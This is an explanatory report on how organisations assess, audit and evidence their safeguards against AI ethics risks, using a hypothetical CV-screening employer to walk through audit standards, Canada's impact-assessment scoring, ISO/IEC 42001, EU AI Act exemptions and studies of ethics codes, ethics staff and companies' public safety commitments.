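# How organisations assess and prove their safeguards against AI ethics risks

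## What must be shown, and what counts as evidence

An organisation that builds or uses artificial intelligence (AI) can harm people even when the software works as intended. It may reject job applicants of one sex more often than the other, expose private data, make decisions that nobody can explain to the person concerned, or leave its staff with no real power to correct the system. These are AI ethics issues. A safeguard, which auditors call a control, is a measure meant to prevent, detect or repair such harm. An audit uses evidence to check a system or an organisation systematically against stated criteria. Assurance is a reviewer's conclusion, at a stated level of confidence, that the evidence supports a claim. The *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) provide for two levels of assurance, limited and reasonable, which depend on what the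 auditor checked, when, and how thoroughly.

Most organisations now have a responsible-AI policy. In a survey of business leaders outside China, run with the consultancy McKinsey for Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the share of organisations without one fell from 24% in 2024 to 11% in 2025. Fewer are acting on particular issues. In 2025, only 30% of respondents considered fairness a relevant risk and 22% said they were actively working to reduce it, both down from the year before. These figures are self-reported, a weakness they share with much of the evidence in this field.

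### One claim, four questions

A hypothetical employer receives 10,000 applications a year. An AI system reads each CV and either passes it to a recruiter or marks it for rejection. Before the employer sends any rejection, a member of staff reads the CV and confirms or overturns the system's decision. Stanford HAI uses nearly the same arrangement to illustrate human oversight. In its version, the employer must also tell candidates about the AI, explain the key factors in the decision, and give them a way to ask a person to reconsider.

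The employer tells candidates and regulators that its safeguards prevent unfair rejection. This statement combines at least four claims, each of which answers a different question.

- Recognition: does the employer see unfair rejection as an issue that this system raises?
- Design: would the review stop unfair rejections if staff did it as described?
- Operation: do staff in fact do it as described, month after month?
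- Outcome: do candidates in fact get fair treatment?

Answering yes to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. An employer can recognise the issue but choose an ineffective remedy, or choose a good remedy that overworked staff skip in the busy season. Candidates may even be treated fairly without a working safeguard, because the AI happens to produce fair results this year. The claim would still be false, because nothing the employer did prevented unfair treatment.

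### Design, operation and outcome

The distinction between design and operation comes from financial auditing. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Under *AS 2201*, its standard for auditing a company's controls over financial reporting, a control has design effectiveness if it would meet its objective when people with the necessary authority and competence operate it as prescribed. It has operating effectiveness if it works as designed in practice and the person performing it has that authority and competence. The PCAOB wrote these definitions with accounting errors and fraud in mind, so they apply to AI ethics only by analogy, though the analogy is good up to a point.

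Applying the design test to the CV review raises doubts before anyone opens a file. A junior recruiter who must justify every overturned rejection to a manager has little real authority, and a reviewer who sees the AI's low score before reading the CV may simply adopt it. A deeper flaw is that the review, as described, never adds the decisions up. Suppose 5,000 men and 5,000 women apply, and the AI passes 24% of the men's CVs and 16% of the women's. Each of the 8,000 rejections may look defensible by itself, because a reviewer can find some objection to most CVs for a popular job. The gap appears only in the totals, so conscientious staff could follow the procedure perfectly and still miss it.

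Operation is a matter of what staff did over a period. Suppose the log shows a reviewer's name beside all 8,000 rejections, and 40 of them overturned. The log looks complete, yet it leaves the main point open: the reviewers may have agreed with the machine because it was right, or because clicking "confirm" takes two seconds. For this reason auditors do not treat all checks alike. The PCAOB rank four kinds of test by the strength of the evidence they ordinarily produce. From weakest to strongest, with the CV review as the example, they are:

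1. Inquiry: asking the reviewers what they do.
2. Observation: watching them do it.
3. Inspection: reading the log and other documents.
4. Re-performance: having a second qualified person review the same rejected CVs afresh, then comparing the verdicts.

Inquiry alone is never enough to conclude that a control works. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the companion standard on audit evidence, notes that observation covers only the moment it takes place, and that people may behave differently when watched. For example, a recruiter who is supposed to read CVs will probably do so in front of an auditor, but may not at other times.

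Two other PCAOB rules help interpret the word "prevent". A control can count as effective despite an occasional lapse, so one careless confirmation would not disprove the employer's claim. It also ordinarily takes less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than that it works, so a few rubber-stamped rejections can be enough to disprove the claim, while a few careful ones are only weak evidence for it.

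Re-performance is less conclusive for CV reviews than in a financial audit, because a recalculated invoice has one right answer, while two competent recruiters can honestly disagree about a CV. A mismatch between them may mean that the first review was careless or only that the case was hard. An auditor would need to know how often careful reviewers disagree before concluding much from a mismatch.

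Outcome evidence shows what happened to the people affected rather than what the organisation did. In the example, it would include the shares of men and women who get through, the complaints that candidates win, and the rejections that staff reverse on appeal. Financial auditors do something roughly similar when they test the figures in the accounts as well as the controls, using what the PCAOB calls substantive procedures. They need both kinds of test because a control can be weak even if no errors have been found. Under PCAOB rules, the severity of a weakness depends on whether there is a reasonable possibility that errors will get through and how large they might be, not on whether one already has.

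Outcomes are much harder for the employer to judge than for the accountant, because there are agreed rules for what makes a figure correct but none for what makes a hiring outcome fair. Stanford HAI point out that a fairness measure which works for a hiring tool may not apply in medical diagnosis, and that the standardised data needed to track fairness over time does not exist. The gap between 24% and 16% is a strong reason to investigate, but it does not by itself prove unfairness, since the two groups may have differed in relevant experience. The employer also never learns how the people it rejected would have done in the job.

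Even a fair outcome would not show that the staff review had caused it. According to the operating log, staff overturned 40 of 8,000 rejections, or 0.5%. If all 40 had been women, the share of women getting through would have risen only from 16% to 16.8%, so the review contributed very little to any fairness in the final result.

### The kinds of evidence on offer

Organisations usually present documents, scores and certificates without sorting them by the question they help answer, so the reader has to work out what each could show. The table gives the most that each kind of evidence can show when the people who produce it do their work well.

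| Kind of evidence | In the CV example | Who produces it | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | A public promise of fair hiring | Management | Recognition |
| Scoping record | A register that lists the CV system and names unfair bias as an issue | The team that runs the assessment | Recognition |
| Self-rating | A place on a scale of levels, from ad hoc to continuously improved | Staff who answer a questionnaire | Recognition; design in outline |
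| Indicator | Share of rejections with a recorded review; pass rates by sex | The team that runs the system, or its analysts | Operation or outcome, depending on what it counts |
| Internal audit finding | A conclusion that reviewers lack time to read the CVs | Auditors inside the organisation but outside the recruitment team | Design and operation |
| Outside audit or certificate | A report on the system, or a certificate for the way the employer manages AI | An independent firm, certification body or public authority | Design and operation within the agreed scope; outcome only if the auditor measures it |
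| Test | Pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name | The developer, the employer or outside researchers | Design; outcome under test conditions |
| Record from use | Review logs, reversals, complaints, hires by group | Staff and software in the course of the work | Operation and outcome |

No row in the table covers all four questions. The cheapest items, statements and self-ratings, are the least direct evidence of what happens to candidates, which may partly explain why they are so common. A document's label is also a poor guide to its contents, since an "audit" that consists of interviews with the recruitment team counts only as inquiry.

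### What makes evidence good enough

The IIA require internal auditors to gather information that is relevant, reliable and sufficient. Each word has a definite meaning.

Information is relevant if it bears on the audit's objective and falls within its scope. A certificate showing that every reviewer took a course on unconscious bias is relevant to their competence, but it has almost no bearing on whether women were treated fairly. Timing and level of detail also matter. For example, a company-wide average can hide a wide gap in one department.

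Reliable information is factual and current. It is stronger when the auditor obtains it directly or from an independent source, when other evidence corroborates it, and when it comes from a well-run system. The PCAOB adds that an auditor who uses information the company produced should test whether it is accurate and complete, or test the controls that keep it so. This duty is especially relevant to AI logs. In the example, the auditor might compare the number of rejections in the log with the number of rejection emails sent to candidates. If the log has 8,000 entries and the mail server sent 9,100 messages, some candidates were rejected at a stage that nobody reviewed, perhaps by an automatic filter on the application form.

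The PCAOB and the IIA define sufficiency slightly differently. The PCAOB defines it as the quantity of evidence, and an auditor needs more when the risk is higher and less when the evidence is better. More of the same evidence cannot make up for poor quality, so 8,000 clicks on "confirm" are no better than 800 if nobody knows what a click means. The IIA asks whether a prudent, informed and competent person could repeat the work and reach the same conclusion. This test is more demanding for an AI system, because the supplier may have updated the model since the audit, and repeating the work then requires a record of which version made which decision.

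How an auditor picks cases also limits what the auditor can conclude. Under the PCAOB's rules, an auditor who examines only suspicious-looking cases cannot project the result to the rest. A representative sample allows that, and software sometimes lets the auditor check every case.

Sometimes the evidence does not exist. An employer may, out of respect for privacy, delete rejected CVs after a month or never ask applicants their sex or ethnicity. It then cannot give old cases to a second reviewer or calculate pass rates by group. The IIA standards require auditors who cannot obtain relevant evidence to decide whether to report its absence as a finding. They probably should if the employer claims to be fair, because it has no means of knowing whether that claim is true.

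### Who does the checking

*Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), sorts audits by the auditor's relationship to the organisation being audited. A first-party audit is internal, as when the employer's own auditors examine the CV review. In a second-party audit, an organisation checks a supplier or another outside party it deals with, such as the firm that sold the employer its screening software. Third-party audits include those done by certification bodies and those required by a law or regulator. Rejected candidates have the most at stake, but they usually have no contract that would let them demand the records.

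An assessment is easier to believe when the assessor is independent of the organisation. According to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the public cares as much about who assures an AI product as about how they do it. The PCAOB treats evidence as more reliable when it comes from an independent source and when the auditor obtains it directly, but for AI systems it is often hard to have both. An internal auditor can open the logs but works for the organisation, while an outside auditor may see only what the organisation hands over. Assurance firms have told the UK government that lack of access to information about the systems is a barrier to their work, and clients may withhold it to protect commercial secrets. The government also considers the quality of current assurance services unclear. Readers told that a system was independently audited therefore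 have reason to ask what the auditor was able to examine.

### From principles to standards

This concern with proof is fairly recent. Between about 2016 and 2019, companies, governments and professional bodies published statements of principle that endorsed values such as fairness and transparency, but left open how anyone would check them. The best known may be the AI Principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which in 2019 became the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Maturity models, audits and formal standards followed, to try to provide ways of checking. In the survey that Stanford HAI reported, 16% of organisations said in 2025 that the OECD principles influenced their practice, down from 21% a year earlier. For two newer documents, both added to the questionnaire that year, the figures were 36% and 33%.

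ISO/IEC 42001, the more cited of the two, is an international standard for the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. Outside bodies can certify organisations against it. The other, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), is a voluntary guide from the US standards agency to finding, measuring and managing the risks of AI. NIST is now revising it. In a July 2025 plan, the White House told the agency to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, among other subjects, so employers who rely on the framework for guidance on unfair bias have reason to check the new text.

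The EU AI Act, by contrast, is binding law. It sorts uses of AI by risk and attaches duties to the high-risk ones, which the European Commission says include CV-sorting software for recruitment. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed those duties (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026), and AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, gives the new date for this category as 2 December 2027. If an employer in the EU advertises safeguards against unfair rejection before then, the Act's high-risk rules do not yet require it to have them.

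## How organisations decide which ethics issues apply and which safeguards to adopt

Scoping means deciding which AI systems and ethics issues an assessment, rule or safeguard covers. Even where the law sets duties, someone first has to decide which systems they apply to and which harms to look for in each. Scoping mistakes are hard to catch later because an auditor who tests a list of safeguards will often not learn what was left off it.

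### From inventory to sign-off

Organisations divide the work differently, but a full process has about seven steps. For the employer that screens CVs, they would run as follows.

1. Inventory: the employer lists every AI system it builds, buys or uses, and names an owner for each. The CV screener is easy to remember. An automatic filter on the application form, which nobody thinks of as AI, is easy to forget.
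2. Screening: a few quick questions pick out the systems that need a closer look. Does the system affect a decision about a person? Does it use personal data?
3. Impact assessment: a team works out who could come to harm, how badly, and whether anyone could undo it.
4. Risk rating: the team turns its findings into a level, which determines how much protection the system needs.
5. Choice of safeguards: the team matches each issue with a measure and records what it left out.
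6. Sign-off: a named manager accepts the remaining risk and lets the system go live.
7. Review: the team repeats the assessment on a schedule and whenever the use changes, for example if managers start using the CV scores to set starting salaries.

Large organisations find it difficult to compile an inventory of their AI systems. For example, the OECD describes the Canadian government's AI Register as an early version, which officials had to piece together from existing sources such as impact assessments, access-to-information requests and answers to parliamentary questions.

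The wording of a screening question can also determine the result. If the question is whether the AI "makes decisions", the employer can answer no, because a member of staff confirms every rejection. The Government of Canada avoids this problem for its own departments. Under its *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a system can be in scope even if it only supports a decision.

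### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they put an automated decision system into use. The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated May 2026, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, meaning measures that reduce the risk. Private employers have no duty to use it, but an open licence lets them. Suppose the employer fills it in for the CV screener, with these invented scores:

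| Risk area | What the questions cover | Maximum | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, groups served, legal authority | 22 | 12 |
| System | Capabilities, developer, who is accountable | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | Explainability, learning during use, use of protected characteristics | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | Kind of decision | 8 | 4 |
| Impact | Rights, equality, privacy, income, reversibility | 52 | 27 |
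| Data | Personal information, security, steps against bias | 55 | 29 |
| Total | | 169 | 90 |

The CV screener's raw score is 90 out of 169, or 53%, which puts it in Level III, "high impact". Level I covers scores up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75% and Level IV up to 100%.

The employer can then lower its score through mitigation. The mitigation questions are worth up to 77 points, with 10 for consultation and 67 for measures on data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. If the employer earns at least 80% of these points (61.6), it deducts 15% from its raw score; otherwise the score stays the same. With 62 points, the employer would reduce its score from 90 to 76.5, which is 45% and therefore Level II, but with 61 points it would stay at Level III.

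That one point matters because the level determines which safeguards are compulsory. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, peer review is compulsory at Levels II, III and IV, so the employer would need it either way. But under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as it stood in 2024, a person had to make the final decision at Level III, while a Level II system could decide without direct human involvement. A department could therefore avoid the requirement for a human decision by earning one more mitigation point.

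The deduction can reasonably be defended because it rewards teams for building in safeguards early and its effect is limited. A system with a raw score of 90% stays at Level IV however much mitigation it has. A department also cannot lower its level simply by adopting the safeguards that the level requires, because it has to complete a new assessment.

Two other features of the scoring are harder to defend. First, an employer can earn the deduction without consulting anyone, since the other mitigation questions alone are worth 67 points. Second, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells teams that do not know an answer to select the option with the lowest score. This is prudent for mitigation questions, because a team gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but it means that unknown risks are scored as low. If the supplier of the CV screener refuses to say how it built its training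 data, and this lowers the employer's risk score by six points, the raw score falls to 84, or just under 50%. The system then drops to Level II without any mitigation.

Some of these unknowns should disappear with time, because departments complete the assessment at the start of design and again before launch, and must update it when the system's functions or scope change. They must also be ready to produce supporting documents. However, the team that wants the system supplies the answers. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, warns that scores from such tools can themselves create risk if they are wrong or misinterpreted, especially when documentation and guidance are poor.

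### The Statement of Applicability

An organisation that follows ISO/IEC 42001, the certifiable standard for managing AI, assesses the risks of its AI systems and their effects on individuals and society, and then decides which controls it needs. It checks its choice against a reference list of 38 controls in an annex to the standard, in case it has overlooked a necessary one. It can also add its own controls. The standard has no points or levels.

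The result goes into a document called the Statement of Applicability. There the organisation lists the controls it considers necessary and gives a reason for each one it includes and each one it leaves out. It may leave out a control because the risk assessment showed no need for it, or because no law or contract requires it. Management then approves the plan for putting the controls in place and accepts whatever risk remains. Part of the employer's statement might look like this:

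| Control | Decision | Employer's reason | What a careful auditor might ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess effects on individuals and groups | Include | The system affects access to jobs | Did anyone compare pass rates for men and women? |
| Keep event logs | Include | The employer must show who confirmed each rejection | Do the logs record how long each review took? |
| Check the quality of training data | Leave out | The supplier trains the model | Did the employer supply past hiring decisions to tune it? |

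Written reasons are useful because an auditor can check them. In the last row, for example, an auditor can find out whether the supplier trains the model, but could not check a bare "not applicable".

However, the reasons can be no better than the risk assessment behind them. If the employer never noticed the gap in pass rates between men and women, it can leave out a control on monitoring results by group and its statement will still be consistent. The organisation also decides what the management system behind the statement covers. If it includes only its product division, the recruitment software will not appear in the statement, even as an exclusion. Outsiders may never see the statement, because the standard does not require the organisation to publish it.

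### Deciding that a listed use is not high-risk

The EU AI Act starts from the opposite end. Lawmakers listed the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, and recruitment is among them. The company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, which the Act calls the provider, can nevertheless conclude that its system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. As the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, it must meet at least one of four conditions. The provider must intend the system to:

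- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it; or
- perform a preparatory task for an assessment on the Annex III list.

None of these helps if the system profiles people. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, such as performance at work. A system that scores CVs very probably does this, so its provider is unlikely to get an exemption. A tool that only puts CVs into a common format is more likely to qualify. The law firm Freshfields lists converting unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task.

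The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) leave little room for the employer to argue that its tool is exempt because a person checks every rejection. Under the draft, a provider cannot exempt a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement" (quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system*, 2026). According to *Employment Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, such involvement counts only as evidence that the task is narrow or preparatory, or that the system improves work already done. The last of these does not fit the employer's tool, which judges each CV before a person does. Angene's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (2026) points out that a tool can be high-risk when it materially influences an employment decision, even if a person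 has the final say. The employer would struggle to argue that its tool has no such influence when staff reverse only 40 of 8,000 rejections.

The European Commission's guidelines on high-risk AI are late and not legally binding. The EU AI Act required them by February 2026, but the Commission published only a draft in May. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported in *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) that the final version was due by the end of the year.

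A provider that claims the exemption must document its assessment before it sells the system or puts it into service. It must give the document to national authorities on request and register the system in an EU database. The Commission had proposed to drop the registration duty, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July 2026 amendment, kept it and shortened the entry. The provider must still state the system's purpose and the condition it relies on, but no longer has to summarise its grounds or list the countries where it offers the system. A rejected candidate who looked up the system would therefore see which exemption the provider had claimed, but not its reasons for claiming it.

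The high-risk rules for Annex III uses now start on 2 December 2027. A high-risk system already on the market by then falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, but a private employer with an older CV screener could stay outside the high-risk rules for as long as its supplier avoids a major redesign. Someone will have to judge which updates are significant, and the supplier has an interest in calling them minor.

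### How firms have made these decisions

The best starting point for evidence of how organisations make these choices in practice is *Organisational responses to the ethical issues of artificial intelligence* (Stahl, Antoniou and colleagues, 2021). The researchers picked ten fields in which AI was likely to raise ethics issues and studied organisations in each, including a Dutch municipality, German health insurers, a large agribusiness and a Cypriot company that used connected devices to monitor employees. Between June and December 2018 they interviewed 42 people, including at least one with technical expertise and one with managerial expertise for each case.

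The interviewees knew about the AI ethics debate and wanted to act on it. Stahl and colleagues sorted the interviewees' safeguards into five groups: raising awareness within the organisation (for example, through ethics review boards and codes), technical measures, human oversight, ethics training, and balancing competing goods such as openness and trade secrets. These were a small fraction of the safeguards the researchers had found in the literature. Few interviewees mentioned risk management or data governance, though some of their employers probably had both but didn't connect them with AI ethics.

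Every technical measure in the study concerned controlling and protecting data, such as encryption, anonymisation or hiring outsiders to look for security holes. The EU's data protection regulation had taken effect in May 2018, a month before the interviews began. The researchers concluded that organisations paid most attention to issues that were regulated or easy to recognise. Problems that build up across society often seemed to lie outside any one organisation's remit. In three of the cases, all the interviewees were technologists with no training in ethics, yet they were acutely aware of privacy.

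This suggests that organisations tend to recognise an ethics issue once a law has named it. If so, the CV employer would probably find the privacy issue without help, but might miss the gap between men and women.

The study is fairly weak evidence of how common these practices are. The researchers acknowledge that the organisations which agreed to take part may have been unusually interested in ethics, so typical firms may do less. The study also relies on interviews, which are a form of inquiry, the weakest kind of audit test. Nobody observed the meetings in which managers adopted or rejected a safeguard. The fieldwork is eight years old and predates the AI Act, so firms probably recognise more issues now.

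### Who pays and who decides

Some of the organisations told Stahl and colleagues that legal, economic, technical or practical limits kept them from following through on their ethical goals. This suggests that the main difficulty with scoping is that whoever decides whether a safeguard is needed often has to pay for it.

In the CV review, if a proper check takes five minutes, 8,000 rejections need about 670 hours, or four months of one person's working time. If the head of recruitment, who pays for those hours, also rates the system, a lower rating saves the department money, while a wrongful rejection harms a candidate who will probably never find out. This can distort the result even if nobody lies, because many answers in an impact assessment are judgement calls. In the Canadian example, the employer needed to lose only six points across 65 questions to drop a level.

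There is still a good case for leaving organisations some discretion. Recruiters know which skills a job really requires and at what stage a mistake can still be put right, and no legislator can foresee this for every employer. Effort also has to be proportionate, because hours spent assessing a spelling checker are not available for the CV screener. In one of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, a machine-learning system for managing the employment insurance workload scored 30 and was rated Level I, which required no peer review or public notice. If that rating was right, a full review would have been a waste. These are reasons to consult the people who know the system, but those people need not also set the rating. The recruitment team could supply the facts, and someone with a different budget could decide what follows from them.

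The usual proposals leave the decision with the organisation but try to let others scrutinise it. One is to require a written reason for each exclusion, as ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act both do. This helps only if someone with an interest in challenging the reason can read it. A certification auditor sees the Statement of Applicability and a national authority can request a provider's assessment, but neither instrument gives a candidate rejected by an AI system the right to see these documents.

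Another proposal is outside review, but the Canadian version shows how hard it is to make the review independent of the original decision. Departments commission their own peer reviews and select the reviewers, and Government of Canada (2025) guidance requires at least one expert at Levels II and III. Level I systems get no peer review, so a department that underrates its system can avoid the reviewer who might have corrected the rating.

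Public registers avoid this problem because anyone can read them without the organisation's invitation. Canadian departments must publish their final assessments, and there is some evidence that outsiders use them. For its 2024 study, the World Privacy Forum interviewed one immigration lawyer and two members of the Treasury Board team that oversees the assessment. The lawyer reads the published assessments to understand how the immigration agency's systems affect decisions about clients, according to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. One lawyer is a very small sample, but a register depends on readers like this, who know the people affected and have a reason to object.

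However, a register does not show systems that their owners never entered. New York City's hiring law has the same gap because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them.

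## Stated principles and promises as evidence of conduct

Suppose the employer's careers page says "We are committed to fair and responsible hiring" and "A recruiter reads every CV before we reject it". Finding one application that a filter rejected unread would disprove the second statement, but no log or statistic could disprove the first. On their own, both show only that someone in management recognised an issue. An outsider can learn more from them if staff act differently after reading them, or if people outside the company can hold it to them.

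### Whether a code changes what staff do

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, intends its code of ethics to guide real decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports a test of whether it does, with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States. The researchers asked participants to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. They told about half that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the rest that the ACM code was the backbone, and gave them a short version and a link to the full text.

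Everyone then read 11 short scenarios and for each chose between two actions or answered "unsure". Most of the scenarios came from dilemmas that programmers had posted on an online forum. In one, a developer can either copy data to a personal drive to work on at home or stay late at the office. Another, which resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, involved software that evades a test. The code of ethics made no statistically significant difference to the answers on any scenario, among students or professionals. Leaving out the two students who had barely looked at the background material did not change this result.

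The data do not show that codes have almost no effect and do not change how technology professionals behave, which is how *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) summarised the finding. On the vignette about collecting user data, 31% of the professionals who saw the code chose the first action, against 39% of those who did not. With about 50 people in each group, a gap on a question like this has to approach 20 percentage points to be statistically significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. It measured stated intentions rather than behaviour. The comparison group had also heard that the company had strong ethical standards, so the experiment tested what a specific code adds to a general appeal to ethics.

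No one seems to have directly replicated McNamara and colleagues' study. The nearest contrary evidence comes from a much larger experiment outside software. In *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2025) had 21,506 people play an online tax game for money, some of whom first promised to be honest, using one of 21 oaths. Ten of the oaths raised tax compliance, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points, an effect too small for McNamara and colleagues to have detected reliably. According to Aarhus University's *A promise is not just a promise*, the most effective oath nearly halved the tax lost. It named the exact act, with participants declaring that they would give honest information when reporting their income from the task.

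Unlike a company code, an oath is made by someone who is about to act on it. If the finding carries over to recruitment, asking reviewers to confirm "I have read this CV in full" at each rejection might influence their conduct more than a page of principles. But the finding comes from an online game, whose players don't face the pressures of a reviewer with 60 CVs to clear before lunch.

Research on ordinary business codes suggests that communication and management support matter as well as the text. Kaptein (2009), in *From Symbolic to Substantive Documents*, cites a review of 79 studies, of which 35% found codes effective, 16% found a weak relationship, 33% found no significant one and 14% had mixed results. One study found that a code could make matters worse. In *Toward Effective Codes*, Kaptein (2011) found that the existence of a code explained very little of the unethical behaviour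 people observed at work. The model explained 32% when it also included the code's content, how often and how well the company communicated it, and whether managers backed it. This is a correlation, and well-run companies may simply have both better conduct and better codes. *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime*, a dissertation that pools earlier studies, reports more favourable results, with codes, enforcement and support from top management all having a positive effect.

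Requiring people to use a method may also work better than giving them a text. In *Implementing AI Ethics in Practice*, Vakkuri and Kemell (2019) report that developers who worked through a structured ethics procedure took more responsibility, even though the researchers had required them to use it.

Codes therefore probably do some good when managers enforce them. Outsiders can download a code, but they cannot see whether managers enforce it.

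### What ethics staff report from inside

Hiring ethics staff costs money, so it looks like stronger evidence of commitment than stated principles, but the staff may have little authority. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Colleagues usually welcomed these staff and agreed with their aims, but nobody had to consult them early, and they could not insist on changes before a launch.

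Three features of the companies made this worse. Product managers controlled time and money and worked to launch dates, so they often called in the ethics staff only after a model had been trained. Companies rewarded measurable results, and engineers given a fairness tool would ask whether they had to score 80% or 85%, a question with no agreed answer. Frequent reorganisations, which gave one intern three bosses in three months, also broke up the personal relationships that staff without formal power depended on.

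Objecting was therefore personally risky. One interviewee, who had started a company's AI ethics work, left because he expected to end up as an unprotected whistleblower if something went wrong. Several interviewees thought the risk was greater for colleagues from marginalised groups.

Ali and colleagues use the sociological term "decoupling" for the gap between what an organisation declares and what happens. The term covers both policies that staff ignore and policies that staff follow faithfully to little effect. The researchers expect AI ethics to be prone to the second kind, because the outcomes of ethics work are hard to measure.

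Some staff in the study did get products changed, so it does not show that ethics teams exist only for appearances. These staff often presented a fairness problem as a quality problem, and one said she very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams. A company may therefore do real ethics work that isn't recorded as ethics, and a company that publishes a great deal about ethics may do little work on it.

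The sample limits what the study can show about how common these problems are. Many people declined to take part, some because of non-disclosure agreements, and those who agreed may have been unusually frustrated or unusually free to talk. Interviews also provide only what auditors call inquiry, which is evidence gathered by asking people questions.

Outsiders learn little from a list of an ethics board's distinguished members unless the company also says whether the board can stop a product and whether it may publish its advice. In June 2022 nine members of the AI ethics board at Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, resigned and made their objection public after the company announced plans for a Taser-carrying drone. Most of the board had advised against the plans, but the board could not prevent the announcement.

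### Scoring companies against their promises

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous behaviour, protecting them from theft and researching risks to society. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies.

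The researchers divided the commitments into 30 indicators, each worth one point or none. For example, they split a general promise about societal risks into four questions, including whether the company empowers its trust and safety team and whether it takes steps to protect children. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, contained enough evidence that it met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

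The average score was 53.3%, with a standard deviation of 19.5 points. OpenAI came top with 83.3% and Apple bottom with 13.3%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. Eleven companies scored zero, and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but the average can't be that high if eleven companies scored zero and none scored full marks.)

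A zero means that the researchers did not find sufficient public evidence, so the scores don't show that companies broke nearly half their promises. For most of the commitments, the companies had never promised to publish any evidence, and some have good reason not to describe their security in detail. Like a transparency score, the result depends heavily on how much companies disclose.

The points a company earns can also be misleading. Fourteen companies got full marks for marking AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they made no audio or image models. Meta earned the point on protecting children for working with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected. The scores also do not show that the commitments changed companies' behaviour, since a company might have done the same without signing.

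Only two companies, Google and Inflection, earned the point for empowering trust and safety teams. This fits what Ali and colleagues heard in interviews, but the support is weak because a company could give its team real power without saying so publicly. Still, a company would have good reason to advertise that its team can block a launch.

### When the promise changes

Organisations can also change the text of a promise after publishing it. Developers of the most advanced AI models publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced the commitments in twelve developers' public frameworks across twelve revisions.

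Developers published some account of what was new for eight of the revisions. Zhu counted 392 material changes in these eight and found that the developers had failed to clearly identify 64% of them. The share falls to 30% if mentioning the general area of a change counts as identifying it. For example, Google DeepMind removed the figure "2x" from a threshold for how much a model may speed up AI research, while its announcement described the thresholds as sharpened.

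Among changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened, removed or relocated a promise. That share falls to just under half of all changes when 173 new commitments are included. Developers gave no clear notice for 70% of weakened commitments, compared with 52% of strengthened ones.

Zhu wrote the rules for classifying changes and made the final decisions, and only language models checked the coding. The models often disagreed about whether a change had been announced fully or only in part, so the 64% is less reliable than the 30%. The difference between weakened and strengthened promises remained when the coder changed. These frameworks deal with catastrophic risks rather than hiring, but the employer could do the same. If it replaced "a recruiter reads every CV" with "recruiters oversee our process", a candidate rejected in March would have trouble proving in June what the employer had promised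 on its page.

California now requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing their framework. Developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must keep a log of how and why their framework's text changed. Zhu points out that a general explanation can satisfy either rule without listing the changes. Publishing a marked-up copy solves most of this problem. When Anthropic published one revision with such a copy, the mark-up showed all five material changes, while the company's written summaries clearly identified only three.

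### The ethics-washing argument

Ethics washing means using ethical statements or bodies to appear responsible without changing conduct. Critics argue that AI principles make this easy because they are vague and nobody enforces them, so a company can adopt them and carry on as before. The company still gains public trust, and lawmakers who think the industry is regulating itself may put off binding rules.

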